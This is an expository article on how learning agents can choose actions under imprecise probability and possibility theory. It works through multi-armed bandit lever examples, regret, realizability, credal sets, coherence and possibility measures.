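# Decision rules for learning agents under imprecise and possibilistic uncertainty

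## What a learning agent does not know

The standard Bayesian account of decision-making assumes an agent that can assign a probability to everything that might happen. An agent that learns by acting, such as a person at an unfamiliar machine, a robot or a trading program, often knows something about its surroundings but not enough to settle on a single probability for each outcome. Imprecise probability and possibility theory are two mathematical frameworks for describing such partial knowledge without filling the gaps by guesswork, and each comes with rules for choosing an action from that description.

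### Two levers

An agent faces a machine with two levers, A and B. Each pull pays either one unit or nothing. The agent knows that lever A pays with probability 1/2. Lever B pays with a fixed probability θ, which the agent does not know.

Each pull is an *action*. The *observation* is what the agent sees next, and the *reward* is a number that measures how good the outcome is for the agent. With this machine the observation and the reward are the same, but in general an agent may observe much that carries no reward. The *history* is the record of all actions and observations so far. A *policy* is a rule that takes the history and gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each action. The *environment* is whatever produces observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions, and the probabilities of those observations and rewards may also depend on the whole history.

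A policy and an environment together fix the probability of every history. Suppose the policy is "pull B first, then stay on B if it pays and switch to A if it doesn't", and θ is 0.8. Then two payments from B in a row have probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a failure on B followed by a payment on A has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

Rewards arrive over time, and the usual way to add them up is the *discounted return*,

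G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a payment ten rounds away counts for about 0.35 of a payment now.

The lever machine is a *multi-armed bandit*, named after an old nickname for slot machines. In the basic version, which the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes, an agent has K arms and T rounds and picks one arm per round. The reward comes from a distribution that depends only on the arm, and the agent sees only the reward of the arm it picked. The original application was medical trials, where each treatment is an arm and each patient is a round. Because a round gives no information about the other arms, the agent has to explore (try B to find out about it) as well as exploit (pull the arm that looks best), and it can't use the same round for both.

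In a bandit, a pull changes only what the agent knows, whereas an action in a *Markov decision process* can also change the state. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) defines such a process by a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions and a transition function, which gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action. A bandit is a Markov decision process with a single state.

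The lever machine has more than one state if B's chance of paying depends on which lever was pulled last. B now pays with probability 0.9 if the last pull was on A and 0.6 if it was on B, while A always pays with probability 0.5. An agent that has just pulled B and looks only one step ahead will pull B again, since 0.6 is more than 0.5, and it will earn an average of 0.6 per round forever. Alternating between the levers earns an average of (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.7. With discount factor γ, starting just after a pull of B, staying is worth 0.6/(1 − γ) and alternating is worth (0.5 + 0.9γ)/(1 − γ²), so alternating is better whenever γ is above 1/3.

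### Regret

Total reward is a poor measure of how well an agent learns, because it depends so much on the machine. A fool in front of generous levers can out-earn a careful agent in front of stingy ones. Bandit theorists therefore compare the agent with someone who knew the best arm from the start. Write μ(a) for the average reward of arm a and μ* for the largest of these averages. The *regret* after T rounds is

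R(T) = μ*·T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)],

where a_t is the arm the agent pulled in round t. Back on the original machine, with θ fixed at 0.8, an agent that pulls A a hundred times expects 50 units where 80 were available, so its regret is 30. If θ is 0.3, the same behaviour has no regret at all. No policy achieves zero regret for every θ, since an agent has to spend some pulls finding out which case it is in.

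An agent can hope for regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average loss per round approaches zero. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), a master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, reviews the standard result. The UCB ("upper confidence bound") algorithm adds a bonus to each arm's average reward so far, with larger bonuses for arms the agent has tried less often, and pulls the arm with the highest total. Over N rounds with K arms and rewards between −1 and 1, its expected regret is at most 8√(KN ln N) + 3K. For two arms and a million rounds, the bound is about 42,000, or 0.04 per round. Every policy has an expected regret of at least √(KN)/10 on some bandit, so no algorithm can do enormously better than UCB on all of them.

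These guarantees assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. If the first pull permanently jams the other lever, and the agent cannot know in advance which lever is better, then under any policy its regret grows in proportion to time on at least one of the possible machines.

### Chance and ignorance

The agent cannot predict the outcome of the next pull of either lever, A or B. It knows the probability of each outcome for A, so its only uncertainty there comes from chance. The outcome of B also depends on chance, but the agent doesn't know the probabilities.

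Badings and colleagues use the standard terms *aleatoric* uncertainty for chance and *epistemic* uncertainty for ignorance. In their example, a self-driving car pushed twice with the same force reaches slightly different speeds by chance, while its mass is fixed but known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. They add that treating the mass as random has no logical justification without information about which masses are more likely.

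People seem to treat known and unknown odds differently. In the experiment associated with Daniel Ellsberg, which Kosoy recounts, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Subjects put a money value on bets that pay $100 if a ball of a given colour is drawn. They typically value red and black equally within each urn, but value both bets on the unknown urn below both bets on the known one. No assignment of probabilities yields this pattern, at least for someone who values money linearly. If such a person gives red in the unknown urn probability p, the two bets on that urn are worth 100p and 100(1 − p) dollars. These sum to $100, so they can't both be worth less than the $50 that each bet on the known urn is worth. This doesn't prove that people are right to choose this way, but it does suggest that a single probability leaves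 out something they care about.

### One prior for everything

Bayesians use probability to represent ignorance as well as chance. A *Bayesian agent* starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the environments it considers possible. It updates the prior by Bayes' rule as observations come in and chooses the policy with the highest expected return over both the unknown environment and the randomness of each pull.

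Suppose the agent's prior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1. After h payments in n pulls of B, its probability that the next pull pays is (h + 1)/(n + 2). With two pulls and no discounting, pulling A twice has an expected return of 1. If the agent pulls B first, the expected return from that pull is 1/2, the same as from A. If B pays, which has probability 1/2, the estimate rises to 2/3 and the agent pulls B again. Otherwise the estimate falls to 1/3 and the agent switches to A. The total expected return is 1/2 + ½·(2/3) + ½·(1/2) = 13/12, so the Bayesian agent starts with B, the lever it knows less about. It needs no special rule for exploration here, because the expected return already includes the value of what it learns from the first pull.

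This policy's expected regret over the two pulls is 0.06 if θ is 0.8 and 0.36 if θ is 0.2. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates this ordinary regret, in which the environment is fixed but unknown, from *Bayesian regret*, which also averages over the prior. For the even prior, the Bayesian regret is 1/6. One can also judge a Bayesian agent by its ordinary regret, and anyone who doubts the prior will want to do so.

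There is some reason to doubt that spreading belief evenly is a neutral way to express ignorance, because the result depends on which quantity the agent spreads it over. An agent who knows nothing about θ also knows nothing about θ², the probability that B pays twice in a row. If it spreads its belief evenly over θ² instead of θ, its probability of a payment on the first pull rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and it now prefers B even for a single pull, although the machine is the same.

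Bayesians have a good answer to this, provided the truth is among the possibilities the agent started with: enough data will make the difference negligible. After 600 payments in 1,000 pulls, both agents put the probability that the next pull pays at 0.600 to three decimals.

### When the truth is not on the list

*Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. For a Bayesian with countably many hypotheses, this means that the true one has a prior probability above zero. Game theorists say that such a prior has a "grain of truth".

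The recovering lever shows what can happen without it. Suppose the agent with the even prior over θ plays the machine on which B pays 0.9 after a pull of A and 0.6 after a pull of B. All its hypotheses are fixed biases, but this lever's bias changes in response to what the agent does. Once the agent settles on B, it sees payments about 60% of the time. After a thousand such pulls it is nearly certain that θ lies between 0.57 and 0.63, and it has no reason ever to switch. By its own estimate it has no further regret, but it forgoes 0.1 per round forever because none of its hypotheses allows B to pay more after a pull of A.

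The agent's *predictions* are fine here, since B does pay 60% of the time when one keeps pulling it. This fits a general result set out in *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about. The result measures prediction by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what then happened. If a Bayesian gives hypothesis h prior weight π(h), its total log loss over all time will exceed that of h by at most log(1/π(h)), whether or not any hypothesis on its list is true. For a prior weight of one in a thousand, this bound is about 6.9. But the guarantee covers only prediction along the path the agent actually takes, and choosing well requires knowing about the paths it doesn't take. Even for prediction, *Embedded Agency* warns that without realizability an agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and its estimate of something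 as simple as an average may be arbitrarily bad.

Adding hypotheses to the agent's list helps against some operators but not all. With the hypothesis "B's bias depends on the last pull", the agent can discover the alternating policy, and a longer list could cover an operator who makes the bias depend on the last two pulls, or the last fifty. A longer list doesn't help when the operator runs a copy of the agent's own program to work out which lever it is about to pull, then makes that lever fail and the other one pay. An agent that chooses deterministically then earns nothing, though one that tosses a private coin earns half. The agent also can't put this operator on its list if every hypothesis must take less computation to run than the agent itself, since running the operator includes running the agent. *Embedded Agency* has a similar case, in which someone must map a road while the builders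 read the map and build the road so as to prove it wrong.

A learner can be outside the realizable setting even when its environment is not adversarial. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Alexander Appel (writing as Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy, argues that this happens whenever the environment is computationally more complex than the learner. The environment is always more complex for an agent in the real world, because the world contains the agent and much else. A learner does not always have to be able to simulate the truth in order to learn it. It might use a few examples to tell two very complicated functions apart without being able to compute either. But it would need to be given those two functions in advance, and nobody can give a learner a short list of exact descriptions of the world.

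Unlimited computing power does not solve the problem by itself. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, is a Bayesian whose hypotheses include every computable environment. But AIXI is not itself computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing a second AIXI therefore falls outside the first one's hypotheses, and theorems that assume realizability no longer apply. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) avoids this obstacle by constructing a class of environments that contains the Bayesian agents who reason about that class, so each agent's hypotheses can include its equals. The agents all have a reflective oracle, an idealised device that gives information about machines that can themselves call it. The construction shows that realizability among equals is consistent, but it offers little to an agent smaller than its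 world.

### Two alternatives to a single prior

One alternative is to keep a *credal set*, which contains every distribution that the agent's knowledge allows. For lever B, this might mean every θ from 0.3 to 0.8. The agent can then judge each action by its lowest expected reward in the set, which is 0.3 for pulling B and 0.5 for pulling A.

The other is to grade states by how possible they are, from 0 for states the agent rules out to 1 for states it has no evidence against. The grades need not sum to any particular total. An agent might give grade 1 to every θ between 0.4 and 0.6 and grade 0.2 to θ = 0.9, which would surprise it but is not ruled out.

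Sets of probabilities have a long history in economics, statistics and philosophy. The economist Frank Knight separated measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), and uncertainty without grounds for a single probability is called "Knightian" after him. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the idea of guarding against the worst case in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). In 1974 the philosopher Isaac Levi argued that a rational person's state of belief may be a convex set of probability functions, and Peter Walley treated the subject systematically in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). Graded possibility began with the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who proposed in *Expectation in Economics* (1949) that people weigh outcomes by how much each would surprise them. Lotfi Zadeh introduced possibility distributions under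 that name in 1978, basing them on his fuzzy sets, in which membership is a matter of degree. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed them into a full theory in a 1985 book, published in French and then in English in 1988.

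## Sets of probability distributions as a state of knowledge

The credal set for lever B has one distribution for each chance of payment from 0.3 to 0.8. The agent calculates the expected value under each distribution and keeps the smallest and the largest.

### Lower and upper expectations

Let X be a finite set of outcomes. A *credal set* M is a non-empty, closed and convex set of probability distributions on X. *Closed* means that if a sequence of distributions in M converges to some distribution, that distribution is also in M. *Convex* means that for any two distributions p and q in M, every mixture αp + (1 − α)q with α between 0 and 1 is also in M.

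Now let f be a function that gives a number to each outcome. The literature calls f a *gamble*, since one can think of it as a ticket that pays f(x) if x happens. Its expected value under p is E_p[f] = Σ p(x)f(x), and its *lower* and *upper expectations* are

L(f) = min E_p[f] over all p in M,  U(f) = max E_p[f] over all p in M.

The *lower* and *upper probability* of an event are the lower and upper expectations of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. For the event that lever B pays, they are 0.3 and 0.8. The lower expectation L and the upper expectation U determine each other, because U(f) = −L(−f). Likewise, the upper probability of an event is 1 minus the lower probability that it doesn't happen.

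A problem from the teaching slides of SIPTA (2026), the international society for imprecise probability, shows how such a set can come straight from data. A cheap blood test cannot tell group A from group B. Among eight people it finds five who are "A or B", one AB and two O. If one takes the sample proportions at face value, AB has probability 1/8 and O has 2/8, while A and B share 5/8 in an unknown split. Two treatments for a disease differ in how effective they are for each group:

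| | A | B | AB | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Treatment 1 does worst if all five are A, with an expected effectiveness of (5 × 0.5 + 0.7 + 2 × 0.1)/8 = 0.425, and best if all five are B, with 0.4875. Treatment 2 has the same lower and upper expectations, but it does worst if all five are B and best if all five are A. Suppose a doctor gives each treatment to one patient. The expected total is then 0.9125 however the five are split between A and B, although the two lower expectations add up to only 0.85.

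L(f + g) is at least L(f) + L(g), and it can be larger because the distribution that is worst for f need not be worst for g. With a single distribution, they are always equal. An agent with a credal set therefore can't value the parts of a plan separately and add up the results, as a Bayesian can.

At one extreme, M contains a single distribution, L and U coincide, and the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. At the other, M contains every distribution on X, and L(f) is the lowest value f can take. This second set represents ignorance more neutrally than an even prior does. An even prior over θ, the chance that B pays, gave a different answer from an even prior over θ², whereas "θ can be anything from 0 to 1" and "θ² can be anything from 0 to 1" describe the same set of distributions. But with this set, an agent who values tickets by L would pay nothing for a ticket on lever B.

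### Ellsberg's two urns

No single prior can make both bets on Ellsberg's unknown urn worth less than $50, since their values have to add up to $100. Kosoy shows how a credal set produces the usual preference for the known urn. Suppose the chance of red in the unknown urn ranges from 1/2 − t to 1/2 + t, for some t above 0 and at most 1/2, and each bet is valued by its lower expectation. The chance of black has the same range, so the worst case for either bet is a 1/2 − t chance of winning. Each bet pays $100 if it wins, so it is worth 100(1/2 − t) dollars, or $40 if t is 0.1, while each bet on the known urn is worth $50. Holding both bets on the unknown urn guarantees $100, so the pair is worth $100.

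It is less clear where t comes from. The subjects know nothing about the proportion of red to black, which, taken literally, makes t equal to 1/2 and both bets worthless. Anyone who would pay $40 either believes something about the urn that the experimenter didn't tell them or is less cautious than the rule requires. So the credal set reproduces the pattern but doesn't predict its strength.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports two further doubts. Katie Steele points out that this analysis makes the choices rational only if the person's beliefs are indeterminate. If the person has an exact probability but cannot introspect it well, rational choices would still maximise expected value under that probability, and no single probability makes Ellsberg's choices do so. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explain the choices without credal sets.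 In ordinary life a stranger who offers a bet often has some advantage, and people who suspect the same of the urn bet can make Ellsberg's choices in a game-theoretic model with precise probabilities. The urn choices are good evidence that credal sets can represent a common pattern of choice, but much weaker evidence that a rational agent needs them.

### What convexity costs

Suppose a factory makes two versions of lever B. One pays with probability 1/3 and the other with probability 2/3, and the agent has no idea which one it faces. The obvious set of probabilities contains only these two values, so it isn't convex. Making it convex adds every probability in between, although the agent knows that none of the added values is correct.

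Adding mixtures to a set of distributions doesn't change its lower expectations. The expected value of f under a mixture of p and q is the same mixture of E_p[f] and E_q[f], so it can't fall below the smaller of the two. Closing the set doesn't change them either. If the agent knows that θ is strictly above 0.3, the greatest lower bound on the expected payment is 0.3 whether or not the set includes 0.3 itself; including it only ensures that some member attains the bound. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) also gives a converse, that a credal set is exactly the set of all p for which E_p[f] ≥ L(f) for every f. The function L and the closed convex set M therefore carry the same information.

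Mixing distributions can lose independence. Cozman's *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* uses the standard example from Richard Jeffrey, which translates directly to the two versions of the lever. Successive pulls are independent whichever version the agent faces, so two payments in a row have probability 1/9 or 4/9. The half-and-half mixture gives two payments a probability of 5/18, but each pull pays with probability 1/2 under this mixture, so independence would require 1/4. A payment on the first pull now raises the chance of a second from 1/2 to 5/9. Independence also fails for every other mixture that gives both versions some weight.

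According to Cozman, Isaac Levi answers that expectations depend only on the convex set, so one may add the missing mixtures whenever necessary. Others have looked for a notion of independence that still holds after the mixtures are added. Under *strong independence*, the set is the convex hull (the smallest convex set around) of distributions that each make the two variables independent. *Epistemic independence* requires that learning the value of either variable never changes the lower expectation of any function of the other. The lever example satisfies both definitions. Under individual mixtures, the forecast for the second pull changes once the first is observed, but the bounds stay at 1/3 and 2/3.

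Whether making the set convex can change the agent's choices depends on its decision rule. Suppose the agent can take a ticket that pays 1 if the lever pays, a ticket that pays 1 if the lever fails, or a sure 0.55. The sure 0.55 has the highest lower expectation, with or without the gaps filled in. Another rule, *E-admissibility*, permits any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Under each of the two original distributions, one of the tickets is worth 2/3, so the sure amount is never best. Once the set includes θ = 1/2, the sure amount becomes permissible, because both tickets are worth only 0.5 under that distribution. Cozman credits Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli with challenging the common view that convexity makes no difference for any agent, including those that use more than lower expectations.

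### What the set stands for

The formulas don't settle where the set comes from, and people who use the same mathematics mean rather different things by it.

On one reading, the members are opinions that the evidence has not yet ruled out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the set as a committee whose members each have a complete probabilistic opinion. One version of this view, which *Inference with Seperately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (2013) calls "sensitivity analysis", holds that one member is correct and the agent doesn't know which. The set then has to be wide enough to include the correct distribution, and something like a confidence interval for θ is a reasonable way to choose it. Levi, in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, complains that Bayesians confuse an exact degree of belief that someone has measured badly with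 a state of belief that has no exact number to measure. In the second case, there need not be a correct member, and a distribution stays in the set unless the agent has a reason to exclude it.

Peter Walley's interpretation is based on behaviour instead. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2008) defines the *lower prevision* of a gamble as the highest price the agent is willing to pay for it (strictly, the least upper bound of those prices), and the *upper prevision* as the corresponding lowest selling price. An agent with the interval from 0.3 to 0.8 buys tickets on lever B for less than 0.3, sells them for more than 0.8, and need not trade at prices in between. A Bayesian has a single fair price for both buying and selling.

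Some lists of prices guarantee a loss. Someone who will pay 0.6 for a ticket on red and 0.6 for a ticket on black spends 1.2 to receive 1, whatever the colour. To rule out such a *sure loss*, *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) requires at least one probability distribution to be compatible with all the prices. No distribution is compatible with the two prices here, because red and black can't both have a probability of 0.6 or more.

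*Coherence* is a stronger requirement. An agent's price for a gamble must take into account every deal that its other prices commit it to. SIPTA gives an example with three outcomes, A, B and O, in which the bounds are 1/8 and 3/8 for both A and B, and 1/8 and 7/8 for O. There is no sure loss, since probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 satisfy all the bounds. But the agent is willing to sell tickets on A and B for 3/8 each. If it sells both, it receives 6/8 and pays out 1 unless O happens, which has the same net result as buying a ticket on O for 2/8. Its stated buying price for that ticket was 1/8, so the price is incoherent and must rise to 2/8. By the same reasoning, the agent's willingness to buy tickets on A and B lowers the upper bound for O to 6/8. Walley's *natural extension* makes all such corrections at once. *n-Monotone exact functionals* (2008) defines it as the smallest coherent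 lower prevision that is nowhere below the agent's original prices.

If the agent has a price for every gamble, coherence comes down to three conditions, which Cozman lists:

- L(f) ≥ min f. The agent will pay at least what the gamble is certain to return.
- L(αf) = αL(f) for α ≥ 0. Doubling the stakes doubles the price.
- L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g). A bundle is worth at least the sum of its parts.

Avoiding sure loss doesn't guarantee even the first of these, as *Convex Imprecise Previsions* points out. An agent that refuses to pay more than 0.5 for a ticket that always returns at least 1 will never lose money on it, but it turns down a sure gain at any price between 0.5 and 1. By the *lower envelope theorem*, the main result here, prices are coherent exactly when they are the lower expectations of some set of probability distributions. An agent that makes its prices coherent therefore has a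 credal set, even if it never considered sets of distributions. It chooses the set by deciding which trades to accept, and the theory doesn't require any member to be the true distribution.

A third reading comes from game theory. Kosoy observes that choosing by lower expectation has the same mathematical structure as a zero-sum game in which the agent picks an action and an opponent then picks the distribution in the set that is worst for the agent. The opponent represents the agent's caution about the part of its uncertainty that it can't quantify, and need not actually exist. On this reading, the set should contain every distribution the environment might use on the next round, given what has happened so far.

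The readings give different probabilities when the agent pulls lever B twice. If θ is unknown but the same on both pulls, the probability of a failure followed by a payment is (1 − θ)θ, which lies between 0.16 and 0.25. If an opponent may reset θ within the interval before each pull, the probability can be as low as 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 or as high as 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Under both readings, the probability of payment on a single pull lies between 0.3 and 0.8, so a learning agent has to specify separately what it knows about successive pulls.

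### Environments with sets in them

To choose between actions, the agent needs a credal set for each one. Kosoy defines a hypothesis as a map H from actions to credal sets over outcomes. Whenever the agent takes action x, the outcome follows some distribution in H(x), which may vary from round to round and depend in any way on the history. An ordinary bandit is the case in which every H(x) has a single member. With reward r(x, y) for action x and outcome y, the least the agent can expect from x is

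L_H(x) = min E_p[r(x, y)] over all p in H(x).

A hypothesis of this kind can be true of a machine that the agent could never describe exactly. The recovering lever has no fixed probability of paying, but "B pays with probability between 0.6 and 0.9" is true in every round. A hypothesis that allows every probability from 0 to 1 for both levers is true even of the operator who runs a copy of the agent's program and makes the chosen lever fail, and the agent can state this hypothesis without simulating the operator.

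A hypothesis that is true in this sense can still be of little use. With A at 0.5 and B between 0.6 and 0.9, an agent that maximizes lower expectations stays on B and earns 0.6 per round, although alternating would earn 0.7. The hypothesis leaves out the regularity that makes alternating worthwhile.

A hypothesis can also specify a probability law only partly. If an agent knows only that a quantity y lies between 0 and 1 and has mean 0.3, the credal set contains every distribution on [0, 1] with mean 0.3. The set is convex, since mixing two distributions with mean 0.3 gives another. Any linear function of y has the same expected value under every distribution in the set; for 10 − 5y, it is 8.5. The expected value of y² ranges from 0.09, if y is always 0.3, to 0.3, if y is 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. The probability that y is at least 1/2 can be anything from 0 to 0.6.

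Bounds on the probabilities of events are not always enough to describe a set of distributions. Consider a lever that pays 0, 1 or 2 units with a mean of exactly 1. Payoffs of 0 and 2 must be equally likely, each with a probability anywhere from 0 to 1/2, and a payoff of 1 has the remaining probability. If we keep only the lower and upper probability of each event under this set of distributions, the bounds also allow payoffs of 1 and 2 to have probability 1/2 each, which gives a mean of 1.5. The theory therefore takes expectations of gambles, rather than probabilities of events, as its basic quantity.

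Kosoy's example is a city that sets its traffic lights every day. Residents drive to the beach or the cinema. The expected total number of leisure trips is constant, but the division between the two roads can change with the weather, the films on offer or the lights. Suppose the expected total is 0.6 (in suitable units) and the lights on the beach road are red for 30 seconds and green for 30. A driver meets a red light half the time and then waits 15 seconds on average, so the mean wait is 7.5 seconds. If the cinema road has 60 seconds of red and 30 of green, the mean wait there is 20 seconds. Total expected waiting then lies between 0.6 × 7.5 = 4.5, if everyone goes to the beach, and 0.6 × 20 = 12, if everyone goes to the cinema, which is the worst case. The city can learn the unknown total from data, but the division between the roads may never settle down, and the credal set leaves it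 unspecified.

Laws about conditional probabilities can also be written as linear equations in the probabilities of the outcomes. For example, "C has probability q whenever A happens" means that P(A and C) − q·P(A) = 0. Kosoy applies this to a patient with three symptoms. Medical studies provide the probability of one symptom under each treatment and the conditional probabilities of another, but the third is too poorly understood to state any law about it.

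### Computing with credal sets

With finitely many outcomes and finitely many linear constraints, linear programming can find L(f) by minimising Σ p(x)f(x) over the probabilities p(x), subject to the constraints. The minimum always occurs at at least one vertex (corner) of the set. The blood-group set has only two vertices, "all five are A" and "all five are B", so checking both is enough.

Listing vertices becomes impractical in larger problems. If there are 20 outcomes and the only constraint is that none has a probability above 1/10, each vertex gives probability 1/10 to ten outcomes and 0 to the others. There are 184,756 such vertices, while the linear program has 20 unknowns.

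In *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*, Liell-Cock and Staton (2026) build credal sets into a programming language. Languages for discrete probability often compile a program into a decision diagram, attach a weight to each random choice and add up the weighted paths. An imprecise coin is then a choice whose weight is left as a variable, and the rest of the method stays the same. For two pulls of lever B, the probability of a failure followed by a payment is (1 − θ)θ, which has exact bounds of 0.16 and 0.25. Each source of ignorance is named, so the language can track which unknown quantities a result depends on.

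Some credal sets have infinitely many vertices. For example, the distributions on three outcomes form a triangle, and those within a given small distance of its centre form a disc. *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* (Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian, 2026) uses domain theory, the mathematics of computations that produce better and better approximations, to treat such cases. It orders credal sets by reverse inclusion, so a smaller set counts as more information and a single distribution as the most information possible. Sets with finitely many vertices serve as the approximations. For the disc, these are polygons drawn around it, each of which gives safe but slightly pessimistic bounds on the probability of an event. As the polygons shrink towards the disc, their bounds converge to the disc's.

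The same framework also covers events that are only partly specified. In one example, a sensor measures a value between 0 and 1. Values from 0.8 to 0.85 are definitely critical, values below 0.7 or above 0.95 definitely aren't, and the status of the rest is unknown. Even if the value is known to be uniformly distributed, the probability that it is critical is only known to lie between 0.05 and 0.25. When a credal set replaces the uniform distribution, Edalat and colleagues take the lowest probability of "definitely critical" as the lower bound, and 1 minus the lowest probability of "definitely not critical" as the upper bound.

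## Possibility measures and the sets of probabilities they stand for

Suppose lever B's chance of paying depends on a spring inside the machine. The chance is 0.8 if the spring is new, 0.5 if worn and 0 if broken. The agent can't see the spring and has no probabilities for these three states, but it has no evidence against a new spring, some evidence against a worn one and strong evidence against a broken one. Possibility theory represents such knowledge with one number for each state.

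### Possibility and necessity

Let S be a finite set of states, exactly one of which is true. A *possibility distribution* π gives each state a degree between 0 and 1, and at least one state must have degree 1. Several states can have degree 1 at once, since it means only that the agent has no evidence against them. The *possibility* and *necessity* of an event A are

Π(A) = the largest π(s) for s in A,  N(A) = 1 − Π(not A).

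An event is as possible as its most plausible state, and it is necessary to the extent that every state outside it is implausible. If the degrees for a new, worn and broken spring are 1, 0.6 and 0.2, the events come out as follows:

| Event | Π | N |
|---|---|---|
| new | 1 | 0.4 |
| worn | 0.6 | 0 |
| broken | 0.2 | 0 |
| new or worn | 1 | 0.8 |
| new or broken | 1 | 0.4 |
| worn or broken | 0.6 | 0 |

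The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the two possibilities: Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B)). The possibility of "worn or broken" is therefore 0.6, not the 0.8 that would result from adding them like probabilities. The necessity of "A and B" is the smaller of the two necessities: N(A and B) = min(N(A), N(B)).

Since some state has degree 1, either A or its opposite must have possibility 1, which leaves three cases. The evidence can favour A (N(A) > 0), count against it (Π(A) < 1), or do neither (Π(A) = 1 and N(A) = 0). *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) observes that a single probability has to represent both evidence for A and evidence against it. A probability of 1/2 may reflect either a known balance or no information at all.

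### Total ignorance

An agent that knows nothing about the spring gives every state degree 1. Every nonempty event then has possibility 1, and only the certain event has positive necessity.

This description doesn't depend on how finely the agent divides the states. If it splits "broken" into "snapped" and "missing", both get degree 1, and the possibility of "broken" is still 1. With an even prior, the same split raises the probability of "broken" from 1/3 to 1/2, because there are now four states instead of three.

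Ignorance expressed as a possibility function also doesn't depend on which quantity the agent uses. If ψ is a function of θ, the degree of a value of ψ is the largest degree among the values of θ that produce it. Ignorance about lever B's chance θ is therefore also ignorance about θ², which wasn't true with the even prior. Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, contrast this with probability densities, which, unlike possibility functions, need a correction factor wherever the change from θ to ψ stretches or squeezes the scale.

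With partial knowledge, too, each state gets the highest degree of possibility that the information permits. Dubois and Prade (2015) call this the principle of *minimal specificity* in *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions*. If "broken" has degree 0.2 and the agent splits it into "snapped" and "missing" without learning anything else, both get 0.2.

### From degrees to a credal set

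One way to give the degrees a numerical meaning is to read Π(A) as an upper bound on the probability of A. The possibility measure then stands for the credal set of all distributions P with P(A) ≤ Π(A) for every event A. The corresponding lower bound is N(A).

Most of the bounds in the table do no work. Those that matter are

P(broken) ≤ 0.2 and P(worn or broken) ≤ 0.6,

or equivalently P(new or worn) ≥ 0.8 and P(new) ≥ 0.4. They concern a chain of events, each inside the next: {new}, {new, worn}, and all three states. Raner (2026), in *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models*, gives the general rule. Let the *α-cut* be the set of states with degree at least α. A distribution belongs to the credal set exactly when it gives every α-cut a probability of at least 1 − α.

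Schollmeyer (2015), in *On the Number and Characterization of the Extreme Points of the Core*, shows how to find the vertices. Divide the total probability into masses, one for each set in the chain. Here {new} has mass 0.4, {new, worn} has 0.4 and the full set has 0.2. To get the degree of a state back, add up the masses of the sets that contain it; for "worn", that is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Every distribution in the credal set comes from sharing out each mass among the states in its set. For a vertex, each mass goes to a single state, and a mass that lands inside the next smaller set has to join the state that received that set's mass. The 0.4 on {new} can't move, which leaves four possibilities:

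| The mass on {new, worn} goes to | The mass on all three goes to | P(new), P(worn), P(broken) |
|---|---|---|
| new | new | (1, 0, 0) |
| new | broken | (0.8, 0, 0.2) |
| worn | worn | (0.4, 0.6, 0) |
| worn | broken | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) |

The credal set is the quadrilateral with these vertices, and the original degrees of possibility can be recovered from it. The largest probability of "worn" is 0.6, at the third vertex, and the largest probability of "broken" is 0.2. Read this way, a possibility measure is a credal set whose constraints are lower bounds on the probabilities of nested events.

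The nesting makes expectations easy to calculate. The lower expectation of a quantity is the sum of each set's mass times the smallest value the quantity takes in that set. Lever B's lowest chance of paying is therefore 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.52. Using the largest value in each set instead gives its highest chance, 0.8. With 20 states, each with a different degree of possibility, Schollmeyer's formula gives 524,288 vertices, but this calculation has only 20 terms.

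### What a possibility measure can't express

A possibility measure always gives some state degree 1, so its credal set contains the distribution that gives that state probability 1, as *Distributionally robust possibilistic optimization problems* (2021) points out. No possibility measure can therefore exactly represent a fair coin, whose credal set contains only the distribution (1/2, 1/2). The same is true of lever A, which the agent knows pays half the time.

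A possibility measure can't represent the interval from 0.3 to 0.8 for lever B exactly either. One of the two outcomes, "pays" and "fails", must have degree 1, so the probability of a payment can range either from 0 up to some bound or from some bound up to 1. The tightest possibility measures that cover the interval allow 0 to 0.8 or 0.3 to 1. For the fair coin, a possibility measure that covers the true probabilities and treats both sides alike must give both sides degree 1, which represents total ignorance even though the agent knows the odds exactly.

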